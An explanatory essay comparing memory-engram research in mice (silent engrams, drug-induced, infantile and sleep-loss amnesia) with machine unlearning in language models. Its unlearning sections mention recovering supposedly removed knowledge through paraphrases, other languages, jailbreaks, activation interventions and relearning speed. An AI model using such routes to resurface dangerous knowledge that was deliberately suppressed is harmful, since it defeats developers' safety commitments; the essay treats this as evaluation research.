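# What engram research says about AI capabilities that survive unlearning

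## Memories that are stored but cannot be reached

An engram is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain and that recall depends on. Neuroscientists look for engrams mostly in mice. They mark the neurons that fire while an animal learns something, then later silence or stimulate those neurons and watch what the animal does. Researchers in machine unlearning, a branch of artificial intelligence, try to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or instructions for building a bomb.

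In both engram research and AI unlearning, a failed memory test does not show whether the information is gone. A mouse that shows no fear in a box where it once received a shock may have lost the memory, or may still store it in a form that the test does not detect. The same is true of a language model that no longer answers a question it used to answer. Surviving information could help a doctor restore a patient's memory, but it could also let somebody recover dangerous knowledge that a company has promised to remove from a model.

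### Availability and accessibility

Since the 1960s, psychologists have distinguished between availability, which is whether memory holds the information at all, and accessibility, which is whether a given cue can retrieve it. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that you can't recall now but remember an hour later, which was available all along. Koriat also describes how Endel Tulving tested people three times in a row on a single word list, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests.

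The experiment behind the distinction was published a year earlier, in Tulving and Pearlstone's (1966) *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. It kept the learning identical for everyone and varied only the test. High-school students around Toronto, 929 of whom had complete records, heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words. The list was arranged in categories of one, two or four words, with each category's name read before its words ("professions", then "engineer, lawyer"). The students knew that they had to remember the words but not the category names, and they did not know what the test would look like. Half of each class then got a booklet of blank numbered lines, while the other half got the category names with blank lines beside them. Since both halves had heard the same recording, they must on average have stored the same amount.

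Students who were given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the gap was too small to be statistically reliable on the list of 12 words in three categories. The gap was widest on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where students with the names recalled roughly 35 words and those without them roughly 16, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126 percent. Everyone then took a second test with the category names in view. Students who had been given only blank lines on the first test now wrote down words they had just missed. Those who had seen the names both times averaged 21.17 words and then 21.20, so repeating the same test made almost no difference.

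Students who were given category names could have guessed some of the words, since a student who reads "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable gap, where students with category names wrote an average of 3.1 more words than students without them. According to published norms, the average word on that list had a 5.2 percent chance of coming to mind from its category name alone, so guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words per student, but the actual difference was 1.7.

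When students recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, whether their booklets had category names or blank lines. The students with blank lines had lost access to whole categories.

Even with the category names in front of them, students missed about a quarter of the words on the longest list with one word per category. Those words may have decayed, or a better cue might have brought them back, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. If guessing is ruled out, recall shows that the information was available, but a failure to recall shows only that this cue did not work. The cue must also not contain the answer. This is partly why Tulving and Pearlstone did not use recognition tests, which show the person the item itself.

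Retrieval succeeds to the extent that the conditions at the test match those at learning. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023) treats this rule, called the encoding specificity principle, as well established in people and other animals. The category names fit the principle, since the students had heard them on the tape. They are natural cues, which reach memory through the senses, whereas an artificial cue directly stimulates the cells that hold the memory.

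### The engram

Experiments with word lists show that a memory store exists, but not what it consists of. The German zoologist Richard Semon had named the stored trace the engram in 1904. *The Mneme* (Semon, 1921), the English edition of his book, defines an engram as the "enduring though primarily latent modification" that a stimulus leaves in living tissue, and calls its reawakening ecphory. Semon was struck that a tiny part of an original situation can bring back the memory of it, whereas a geyser erupts again only when all the conditions for an eruption recur. He also used engrams to explain heredity, proposing that they pass from parent to offspring. Present-day engram research keeps his distinction between a dormant trace and its reawakening, but concentrates on what a single animal learns.

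Researchers took a century to find the engram, the physical trace of a memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on a maze, cut out pieces of their cortex and found that the amount of tissue he removed affected the memory but the location did not. After more than thirty years, he declared the engram elusive. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) places the turning point in 2009 and the years after, when new tools let researchers kill or reactivate the particular cells that had taken part in learning. Josselyn and Tonegawa set three conditions for an engram cell: learning activates it, learning changes it physically or chemically, and part of the original situation later reactivates it, producing recall.

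Other definitions are looser or stricter. Guskjolen and Cembrowski report that researchers usually ask for at least two of four properties: activity during learning, a lasting change, reactivation during recall, and being necessary or sufficient for recall. A 2026 review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, insists on causal proof. Silencing the cells should impair the memory and stimulating them should produce it, and cells that have not passed such tests count only as an active group. The stricter standard suits the question of hidden memories better. A silent engram is one that artificial stimulation can reactivate but natural cues cannot, so its cells fail the last of Josselyn and Tonegawa's conditions if one reads it literally. Only an intervention can reveal them. (Josselyn and Tonegawa accept silent engrams all the same.)

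This evidence doesn't establish what changes inside the cells. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, still call the engram a hypothetical construct. They describe competing accounts in which the information is stored in the strength of synapses (the junctions between neurons), in molecules inside the cell, or in the wiring of whole groups of cells. An experimenter can therefore show that stimulating certain neurons produces recall without knowing which property of those neurons carries the memory.

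### Weights, fine-tuning and machine unlearning

In an artificial neural network, researchers already know which part learning changes. The network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, and learning changes the adjustable numbers in those calculations, called weights. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides any learning system into a part that experience alters and a part that stays fixed. In a network, these are respectively the weights and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations. A large language model uses billions of weights to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

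Training adjusts the weights to make those probabilities better. For each token in the training text, a program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* the losses add up:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns with its current weights. The program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has finished its main training, usually with a much smaller and more specialised set of examples.

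Each passage of training text slightly changes a vast number of weights, and millions of other passages change the same ones. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has no equivalent of a database row that can be found and deleted, because what it learned from a sentence is spread across its weights and mixed with everything else.

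The strict definition of machine unlearning gets around this by describing the result and leaving the method open. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out as follows. Take the full training data *D* and mark the part whose influence should disappear, the forget set *F*. What remains is the retain set, *R* = *D* \ *F*. Now train a new model from scratch on *R* alone. This retrained reference model never saw the forget set, so it is the standard for real removal. Training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model Θ′ has the same distribution as the retrained model Θ_R. A common approximate version asks that, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

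Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and that the inequality also hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell which model it is looking at. If the comparison covers the weights themselves, that includes a test that trains both models further and times them. If it covers only their answers to prompts, it does not, and two models with matching answers may still differ in how fast they relearn.

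Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, so developers take shortcuts. Most methods in the survey by Prenkaj and colleagues minimise some form of

(loss that rewards forgetting on *F*) + λ · (ordinary loss on *R*)

where λ sets how much the retained material counts. In the simplest case the developer runs training backwards on the forget set, which lowers the probability of those passages, while ordinary training on the retain set protects the rest. The reference model appears nowhere in this formula. The optimisation succeeds as soon as the model stops producing the material, whatever remains in the weights.

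Many researchers also use the word "unlearning" without a reference model in mind. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning in language models as removing specific knowledge while leaving all other capabilities intact. Yoon and colleagues object that this goal differs from matching a retrained model and should have a different name. Their case is strongest where the two goals require opposite behaviour. A model that refuses every question about the forget set gets a perfect forgetting score, but the retrained model would attempt an answer, and would often be right if the same fact also appeared in the retain set.

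The practical part of the objection is the difference between suppression and deletion. Suppression leaves the trace in place but stops it from showing in behaviour, while deletion removes it, so that relearning is no faster than in a learner that never had it.

### Facts, events and capabilities

What counts as a trace depends on what the learner learned. A fact is a single piece of knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but even a fact's boundaries can be unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned this one may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A memory of an event is of something that happened at a particular time and place, such as the shock that a mouse received in a certain box. Such memories can lose detail without vanishing. In rodents, according to Guskjolen and Cembrowski, the version that depends on the hippocampus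 is detailed and tied to its setting, and the version that the prefrontal cortex supports weeks later is closer to a gist.

A model has a capability when it can do a whole class of tasks, including ones that never came up in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's system and later has to remove their influence. The model may then refuse every problem in the forget set (the data it was meant to unlearn) and still solve new problems better than if it had never trained on that data. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability, and testing for it requires problems from outside the forget set.

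Most engram experiments test memory for events, while most unlearning experiments test facts and capabilities. So when a result in mice resembles a result in artificial neural networks, the two may involve different kinds of memory as well as different kinds of learner.

### Three ways to find a hidden trace

The easiest way to reach a stored memory is to use a better cue, which may be a category name for a person and is another prompt for a language model. Yoon and colleagues list paraphrases, questions in other languages and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's restrictions) among the inputs that have brought back content that models had supposedly forgotten. If a new cue brings back the information without supplying it, that proves the information was still stored, but no number of failed cues proves that it is gone.

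The method that Prenkaj and colleagues propose leaves the unwanted knowledge in the model. It changes none of the original weights and attaches small modules that reduce the activity of selected neurons when the input concerns the unwanted topic, so anyone who detaches the modules has the original model back. They nevertheless conclude that the knowledge is gone and not merely harder to reach, because the treated model's recall score on a set of adversarial prompts was 0.052, against 0.250 for the strongest competing method.

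Researchers can intervene directly on a system's internals without having to find the right question. Neuroscientists have used light to switch on engram cells in mice with amnesia, and the lost fear returned. The counterpart in neural networks is to alter the activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. An intervention can prove that what it switches on is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that an ordinary cue would do the same.

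The remaining method is to teach the material again and measure how long it takes. Psychologists call the reduction in training "savings." *Memory Self-Regeneration*, a 2025 paper on image generators, applies the same reasoning to models and treats unlearning as unreliable if the erased concept comes back quickly. The relearning speed should be compared with that of a learner that never had the material, which for a network means the retrained reference model. Faster relearning than this proves that something useful survived, but not that the original memory did. For example, someone who has forgotten every line of a Russian poem but still speaks Russian will relearn it sooner than someone who never knew the language would learn it.

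## Reactivating a memory that amnesic mice cannot recall

The mice whose lost fear returned under light had retrograde amnesia, the loss of recall for events before an injury or drug. Experimenters had caused it by injecting a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. Most neuroscientists attributed this kind of amnesia to failed storage, because they believed a new memory needs new proteins to last. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT found that enough survives the drug for light to bring the fear back. Researchers still disagree about exactly what survives.

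### Making a memory's cells respond to light

Neurons that have just been active switch on certain genes, among them one called *c-fos*. Experimenters use this to make active neurons tag themselves. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the procedure, which Xu Liu and colleagues in Tonegawa's laboratory used in 2012:

1. The mice carry an added gene for tTA, a protein that can switch on other genes. The added gene has the same on-switch as *c-fos*, so a neuron makes tTA when it is active.
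2. Experimenters inject a harmless virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The virus delivers the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens in blue light. This gene sits behind a switch that only tTA can operate.
3. The mice eat food containing doxycycline, an antibiotic that keeps tTA from reaching that switch. Neurons that fire during this time stay untagged.
4. About a day before the lesson, experimenters take the doxycycline away. Neurons that fire during the lesson now make channelrhodopsin. Afterwards the antibiotic goes back into the food, and tagging stops.
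5. Days later, an optic fibre carries pulses of blue light to the dentate gyrus. The channels open, positively charged ions flow into the tagged cells, and those cells fire.

A fluorescent protein attached to the channel makes the tagged cells visible under a microscope. Because the tagging window lasts about a day, some of these cells will have fired for reasons unrelated to the lesson, so researchers have to test whether the cells matter to the memory. When Liu and colleagues switched on cells they had tagged during fear training, the mice froze in a box where nothing bad had happened to them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that when other researchers silenced such cells with light during recall, the fear weakened.

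Before optogenetics, the control of cells with light, researchers often could not tell whether an animal had failed a memory test because of a problem with learning, storage or recall (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017, *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*). Ryan and colleagues applied optogenetics to this problem.

### The 2015 experiment

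The researchers taught mice to fear a particular box. In this procedure, called contextual fear conditioning, a mouse explores a box and receives a few electric shocks through the floor. When it returns to the box later, it freezes, which is a sign of fear. The experiment also needed a second box that the mice would not confuse with the first. In a follow-up, *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) used a training box with a grid floor, red lighting and a smell of vinegar, and a second box with a smooth floor, bright white lighting and a smell of almonds.

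Before tagging any cells, Ryan and colleagues shone blue light into the dentate gyrus of all 18 mice and saw no freezing. They then withdrew the doxycycline, shocked the mice in the training box and immediately injected 10 with saline and 8 with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis.

The next day, the saline mice froze in the training box and the anisomycin mice froze substantially less. The day after that, all the mice spent 12 minutes in the other box, with the light off, on, off and on again for three minutes each. Neither group froze while the light was off. Both froze when it was on, with no detectable difference in how much they froze. On the third day, the anisomycin mice still had amnesia in the training box, so the light had not restored their fear of the box itself.

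With groups of 8 and 10, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed, but Ryan and colleagues obtained the same result in several other ways. Freezing is a passive response, so they also let mice move around an area in which one zone triggered the light. The 10 anisomycin mice avoided that zone as much as the 12 saline mice did. The light also produced recall after a different protein-blocking drug, cycloheximide. It produced recall when aimed at the lateral amygdala, a region involved in fear, after mice had learned to fear a tone (9 mice in each group), and at CA1, another part of the hippocampus (9 anisomycin and 10 saline mice). In CA1, 4 pulses a second worked in both groups, although 20 pulses a second had failed in an earlier attempt with normal mice. An artificial cue can therefore fail even though the memory is there, just as a category name can fail to bring a word to mind.

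The team also tested whether light could frighten mice for reasons unrelated to memory. They tagged cells in eight mice that visited the training box but never received a shock, and gave half of them anisomycin. Light on those cells caused no freezing. In another control, mice were shocked while the team silenced CA1, which lies downstream of the dentate gyrus and which the mice needed to form the memory. Light on their tagged dentate gyrus cells later produced no recall. This control matters most for the question of storage because it rules out that light on any cells active during a shock will cause fear. Recall by light therefore depends on something that forms during learning and that anisomycin had not removed.

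### What the cells had lost and what they had kept

The standard theory of memory is that learning strengthens the synapses between neurons that fire together. Ryan and colleagues tested whether this had happened in the tagged cells. A day after training, they recorded from pairs of tagged and untagged neurons in the dentate gyrus while stimulating the fibres that reach them from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with most of its input. In saline mice, the tagged neurons responded more strongly than the untagged ones and had more dendritic spines, the small protrusions on a neuron's branches where most of its excitatory synapses sit. Anisomycin mice showed neither difference.

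The team had also tagged cells in CA3, a neighbouring region that receives output from dentate gyrus neurons. When they stimulated the tagged dentate gyrus fibres, tagged CA3 cells were still more likely to respond than untagged ones in the anisomycin mice, as they were in the saline mice.

They found the same in living animals by counting the tagged cells that became active again during recall. In amnesic mice, the training box reactivated fewer tagged cells in CA3 and the amygdala than it did in saline mice, but still more than expected by chance. Light on the dentate gyrus reactivated as many of these cells in amnesic mice as in saline mice. These counts come from only three or four mice per group.

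The amnesic mice had lost the extra synaptic strength and the extra spines, yet light still produced recall, so Ryan and colleagues conclude that neither stores the memory. They consider the preferential connections between engram cells the best remaining candidate because those connections survived wherever the memory did. On this account, strong synapses let natural cues, such as the smell of the box, excite the engram cells enough to make them fire. Tonegawa told MIT News that the conclusion was provocative because neuroscientists had long believed that synaptic strength stores memories.

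### From silent to active

Roy and colleagues called this condition a silent engram. To test how long it lasts, they repeated the experiment with separate groups of 8 to 12 mice, applying the light 2, 5 or 8 days after training. Anisomycin mice froze under the light at all three times but still had amnesia in the training box afterwards. Throughout, their tagged cells in the dentate gyrus had fewer spines than those of saline mice, and the light still reactivated the downstream engram cells.

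At a quarter of the laser's power, saline mice froze and amnesic mice did not, although the light activated about as many tagged dentate gyrus cells in both groups. In the amnesic mice the signal weakened downstream, so fewer engram cells in CA3 and the amygdala responded. At half power the difference disappeared. A silent engram is therefore weaker than a normal one even when experimenters stimulate it directly, and testing only at a single bright setting would have hidden this.

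To test whether the connections were necessary, Roy and colleagues used a gene for part of the tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from releasing their signals. Blocking the engram cells that feed into the dentate gyrus did not prevent recall under light, but blocking the output from the dentate gyrus to CA3 did, in both saline and anisomycin mice. Saline mice with this output blocked still recalled the training box normally, probably because the entorhinal cortex also connects directly to CA3. The experiment shows that the signal triggered by light has to travel from the dentate gyrus to CA3. Roy and colleagues call this causal evidence that connectivity is the basis of the retained memory, but a path can be necessary for recall without storing the information.

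Their last experiment is more convincing. Roy and colleagues made only the neurons active during training produce large amounts of a permanently active version of PAK1, an enzyme that helps spines form. They infused anisomycin into CA1 alone. Five days after training, the CA1 engram cells had regained a normal number of spines, and the mice froze more in the training box than amnesic mice without the extra enzyme, with 15 mice in each group. They did not become more fearful in a neutral box. The training box again worked as a natural cue, without light stimulation. PAK1 carries no information about the training box, so at least part of that information must have been in the brain all along.

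It is a separate question whether wiring is stable enough to store memories. Mackenzie (2026) reports in *How memories may survive hibernation* that hibernating mice rapidly lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centres, while key hubs survived. If memories survive this loss, they cannot depend on every connection. They might depend on the hubs, or many connections might hold overlapping copies of the same information.

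### Was the dose too low?

Experimenters can use only so much anisomycin, because cells have to make the channelrhodopsin tag in the hours after training, when the drug is supposed to be blocking new proteins. Ryan and colleagues chose a dose, which Hoshiba and colleagues describe as moderate, that caused amnesia but left as many tagged cells as in mice given saline. Counts of cells containing another activity-related protein confirmed that the dose reduced protein synthesis in the dentate gyrus. But a dose that lets cells make channelrhodopsin may also let them make some of the proteins that strengthen synapses. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the amnesia was incomplete, because the training box still reactivated more engram cells than chance would predict.

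Their measurements don't rule out such a remainder. They measured strength at the synapses that bring signals into the dentate gyrus, but light-triggered recall depends on the synapses that carry signals out of it. At those output synapses, they counted how often a CA3 cell responded at all. A synapse too weak to cause a measurable response would count as no connection, so the apparent difference in wiring could partly be a difference in strength.

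Tonegawa's side can accept that the connections have some strength. Roy and colleagues accept that connectivity depends partly on the strength and number of synapses, which is why they expected weak light to fail. A 2016 review, *What is memory?*, depicts storage in the amnesic brain as a set of weak synapses specific to the engram. That version is easier to defend, but it departs less from the standard theory. If a memory consists of weak synapses between the right cells, then synapses still store it, and the drug has removed only the later increase in their strength.

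Blocking protein synthesis more thoroughly gives a different result. One team blocked it for six hours and found that artificial recall disappeared. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (2026), the same team combined anisomycin with cycloheximide and again found that artificial recall was impaired. They note that earlier studies had produced conflicting results.

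These results would suggest that storage failed if the engram cells could still fire normally when stimulated. The memory would then need some new protein, and the mice in the 2015 study would have kept their memory because the drug was mild. But a heavier block can also reduce the amount of channelrhodopsin in the cells, or harm them in ways unrelated to memory. So the 2015 result shows that amnesia can occur while much of the memory remains, but leaves open whether a memory can survive without any new protein.

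### What a freezing mouse remembers

The mouse freezes under blue light, which shows that activity in the tagged cells leads to fear. But many different memories could produce the same behaviour, and a mouse, unlike a person, cannot describe what it recalls, so freezing does not show whether it remembers the box, the shocks, both or neither. The place-avoidance test also shows that the mouse finds the state produced by the light unpleasant enough to avoid, but it reveals little about the content of that state.

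Part of an engram can be enough to produce the response. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, divided a learning session into periods, such as when something striking happened or when the mouse behaved in a certain way. Cells associated with particular periods were enough on their own to drive expression of the memory. ESPCI's *How the hippocampus builds memory piece by piece* concludes that the brain may assemble a memory from parts recruited at different moments. So amnesic mice might have lost some of those parts and still freeze as much as other mice.

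A further difficulty is that the experimenters added the tag that records which cells were active in the training box. Even if the drug had destroyed every link from the box's sights and smells to those cells, the experimenters could still use the tag to activate them with light, and the mouse would still freeze if the cells remained connected to fear. Recall under light therefore does not prove that the brain could still identify which cells represented the box.

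A 2015 experiment by Ryan and colleagues addresses this problem. They let 22 mice explore a harmless box, tagged the active cells, and gave half of the mice anisomycin. Later they shocked the mice while activating the tagged cells with light. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe this technique as a way of creating a false memory, in which an animal links a new event to an old engram. Both groups later froze in the explored box but not in a different one, while 13 mice that went through the procedure without the light froze in neither. The freezing happened without light, so the features of the explored box must have reached the right cells, even in mice that had received anisomycin. The drug had evidently not erased the link between those cells and that box.

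That is still far from a full memory of an event. In *What have we learned about the engram?*, Najenson (2021) argues that a memory trace can last while its content changes with time and experience, so it is unclear what counts as the same engram. Finding the same cells active on two occasions does not show that they held the same information both times.

### Accessible to what?

Najenson also objects to the inference from the findings to the theory. Tonegawa's group concludes that synaptic strength matters only for retrieval, and Najenson replies that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of accessibility.

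The step is open to question because the mouse experiment differs from the one in which the word was originally used. Tulving and Pearlstone's students all heard the same recording, and only the cues on their test booklets differed. In the mice, the cue stayed the same and the drug changed the engram cells. Calling the result a problem of access assumes that the part of a cell that stores a memory can be separated from the part that makes it reachable. But the strength of the synapses leading into an engram cell helps determine whether that cell responds to one box or another. That strength is information about what happened, so a mouse that loses it has arguably lost a piece of the memory as well as the way to reach it.

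Tonegawa's side can answer with the PAK1 experiment. Extra spines on the tagged cells restored fear of the training box but not of a neutral one, so the connections that distinguish the two boxes must have persisted in some weak form. On this reading, strengthening the synapses makes the memory easier to recall without changing its content. The reply is good, but it depends on the weakened synapses having kept their relative strengths, which neither study measured synapse by synapse.

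### Failed storage or failed retrieval?

Researchers argued about drug-induced amnesia long before they could stimulate engram cells. *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia* (2006), which introduced a journal's special section on the subject, describes two camps whose views still hardly overlapped after decades of work. *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia* (Miller and Matzel, 2006) attributes the disagreement partly to unclear definitions and partly to real differences in theory.

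The storage-failure view is the consolidation hypothesis. On this view, a new memory is fragile until proteins stabilise it over the following hours, so a treatment destroys the memory if it interrupts this process but does no harm if it comes later. This timing effect is the best evidence for the hypothesis, and Ryan and colleagues confirmed it when they found that anisomycin injected 24 hours after training had no effect.

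Miller and Matzel hold that synapses store a memory within milliseconds. If so, an injection after training comes too late to prevent storage, and the amnesia must come at least partly from a failure of retrieval. Decades before optogenetics, researchers had found that amnesic animals often regained a memory after a reminder, such as a brief return to the training context or another shock. Those who attribute the amnesia to failed storage can reply that a second shock is also new training, which may rebuild a damaged memory rather than reveal an intact one.

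That reply does not explain why a second dose of the amnesia-causing drug, given shortly before the test, can bring the memory back. The drug teaches the animal nothing about boxes or shocks. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, cite several such experiments. They attribute the recovery to state-dependence, meaning that the bodily state the drug causes becomes part of the fresh memory, so an animal tested later in its normal state is missing an important cue.

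This explanation conflicts with both Tonegawa's and the consolidation hypothesis. If amnesic mice can't recall the box because their engram cells lack strong synapses, a second dose should not help, since a drug that blocks protein synthesis cannot build the missing synapses before the test. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio add that the drug causes amnesia even when given after an animal recalls an established memory. Ryan and colleagues found this too, in 22 mice. The synaptic changes from the original training were presumably in place by then, because the mice had just shown that they remembered. In *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, Gisquet-Verrier (2022) denies that stronger synapses support memory at all. Seizures and electrical stimulation also strengthen synapses, so the strengthening may not store a memory, just as exercise makes a muscle grow without recording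 the movement in it.

The synaptic account has answers to both points. The drug state may add one more cue, and several cues together might excite weakly connected cells that the box alone cannot. Many neuroscientists also think that recalling a memory makes its synapses changeable again for a few hours, in which case the drug could undo changes that were already in place. *Brain Star Award Winner Sung Mo Park*, from the Canadian Association for Neuroscience, describes newer evidence that synaptic strength controls retrieval directly, published in 2026 by Sungmo Park and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They silenced engrams in healthy mice by optogenetic stimulation, then restored recall with a peptide that keeps receptors containing GluA2 at the synapse. The peptide worked only if the engram cells were highly active at the time. If synaptic changes were merely a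 by-product of activity, stabilising these receptors should not have brought the memory back.

Ryan has since joined Miller in arguing for a broader version of the retrieval-failure view. In *Rethinking Memory Impairments*, Alfei, Miller, Ryan and Urcelay (2025) argue that amnesic treatments just after training or recall cause new learning, which interferes with the original memory and makes it depend heavily on the right cues. They maintain that suitable cues can reverse most, if not all, of these impairments. Interference easily explains why the timing of a drug matters, because the animal would be learning about the drug's effects while the original memory is still active. But interference alone would not predict the missing synaptic strength in amnesic engram cells.

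Defenders of storage failure can object that the retrieval-failure view risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a memory fails to return, someone can say that the right cue has not been found yet. For the same reason, it is no easier to prove that storage failed. Retrieval theorists can answer the objection only by specifying in advance when recovery should fail. One such case is the mice whose CA1 was silent during training. The memory never formed in those mice, and shining light on the tagged cells did not produce recall.

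## Memories that become unreachable without drugs

A drug that stops neurons from making proteins also disturbs much else in them, so the silent engrams it leaves behind might be just a side effect. Researchers have since looked for silent engrams in mice that lost a memory for other reasons: they formed it in infancy, two weeks had passed, they had missed sleep, or they carried genes that cause an Alzheimer's-like disease. In all four cases, shining light on the tagged cells brought the memory back. In some cases but not others, the mice could still remember later without the light.

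### Memories from infancy

Mice, like people, lose most of what they learn as infants. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), Power, Stewart and colleagues gave mice shocks in a box at 17 days of age. A day later, these mice froze more in the box than mice that had visited it without shocks, but after eight days the two groups no longer differed (9 mice in each). Mice trained the same way as adults, at 63 days, remembered at both times.

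To tag the infant memory in a way that would last into adulthood, the researchers bred mice in which an injection two hours after training makes recently active cells permanently produce the light-sensitive channel. At 63 days old, 46 days after the shocks, the mice froze in an unfamiliar box when blue light was shone on their tagged dentate gyrus cells. Mice that had been in the training box as infants but were not shocked did not freeze under the light, although they had just as many tagged cells. In the shocked mice, the light also reactivated tagged cells in the amygdala more often than expected by chance, so the connections between distant parts of the engram had survived the brain's growth. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a separate study, by Guskjolen and colleagues, in which light also recovered forgotten infant memories in adult mice.

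Power and colleagues also tested memory for a place. Infant mice learned which of several holes in a maze led to an escape, and eight days later they had forgotten. When tested as adults, mice that received three minutes of light beforehand spent more time around the old escape hole than in two of the other three zones, though not reliably more than in the third. Mice without light showed no preference. Unlike freezing, a preference for the right part of the maze can't be explained by general fear, so the light must have made some information about the location usable again.

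To produce lasting recall, the researchers used the same false-memory technique as in the drug-treated mice, shocking adults while light activated the cells for the infant box. The mice later froze in that box without any light, but not in a different one. Power and colleagues describe this as permanently reinstating a lost infant memory, which claims too much, because the fear came from the adult shocks. The link between the box and its cells had survived from infancy, but the mice could no longer use it under ordinary conditions. Young mice could normally learn to associate a shock with a box they had explored earlier, but only if the shock came before the forgetting set in.

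Some mice keep their infant memories, so a growing brain does not have to lose them. The team injected pregnant mice with a substance that mimics a virus, or with an immune signalling protein called IL-17a. Their male offspring still feared the box 8 and 15 days after infant training, while the females forgot as usual. The males had more engram cells in the dentate gyrus, and those cells had more and larger spines.

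### Objects that adult mice forget

Adult mice forget too. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) tested memory using mice's tendency to investigate new objects more than familiar ones. A day after seeing a pair of objects, mice preferred a new object to an old one. After two weeks they spent about equal time on both, as if neither were familiar. By then the engram cells had fewer spines, and fewer of these cells became active during the test, although the number of tagged cells had not changed.

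Three minutes of light on those cells just before the test restored the preference for the new object in 8 mice, while 11 mice without light showed no reliable preference. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04). The test followed immediately, so it does not show how long the recovery would have lasted.

The memory also returned without light when mice spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test. Mice that had never seen the objects learned nothing measurable in five minutes with them, so the reminder must have relied on something that remained from the first training. Only five mice received the reminder, but the effect was clear, and more of their engram cells became active again.

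O'Leary and colleagues could also slow or speed up the forgetting. Mice still remembered after two weeks if they lived in cages with extra toys and objects, or if they received an inhibitor of Rac1, a protein that helps reshape spines, right after training. Daily doses of a Rac1 activator sped up forgetting, as did repeated visits to the training box with the objects removed. After six such visits, mice failed a test at one week that other mice passed.

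O'Leary and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the empty-box result. The mice that visited the empty box explored both objects more than the control mice did, so they may have recognised the old object and found its reappearance interesting. The researchers therefore repeated the visits while silencing the engram cells with light. The 12 mice with silenced cells still preferred the new object a week later, and the 10 without silencing did not. Visiting the empty box evidently weakened recall only if the visit activated the old engram.

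### When recall lasts after the light is off

Six hours without sleep can also make a memory unreachable. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026) placed a male mouse in an arena with its cagemate in one wire cup and a stranger in another, and the mouse spent more time with the stranger. A day later, rested mice gave the two equal attention, which the researchers take as a sign that the stranger had become familiar. Mice that had been awake for the six hours after the first meeting still preferred the stranger. Five minutes of light on their tagged dentate gyrus cells before the test removed this preference, but only if the cells had working light-sensitive channels.

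A missing preference is weak evidence of memory, since anything that made the mice less curious would have the same effect. A further experiment removes most of this doubt. Mice met one stranger, lost six hours of sleep, met another stranger two days later and lost sleep again. The researchers tagged the cells from only one of these meetings. After light stimulation of those cells, the mice spent more time with the stranger from the untagged meeting, whether it came first or second (12 mice in each group). The light restored only the memory of the stranger from the tagged meeting, although about 30 percent of the tagged cells were active in both meetings.

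The recovery outlasted the stimulation. Mice that received light three days after the meeting recognised the stranger on day five without further stimulation. Sarma and colleagues also retested earlier groups on day six, and mice stimulated on day one still recognised the stranger. That result is harder to interpret because these mice had met the stranger again during their first test and could have learned from it. The mice tested only on day five had not met the stranger again before their test.

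Roflumilast, an approved drug that slows the breakdown of the signalling molecule cAMP, restored recognition when sleep-deprived mice received it 30 minutes before the test. It worked even five days after the meeting. When mice received it on day three and took the test on day five, it did not restore recognition. So the drug restored access only for a short time, while the light had a lasting effect.

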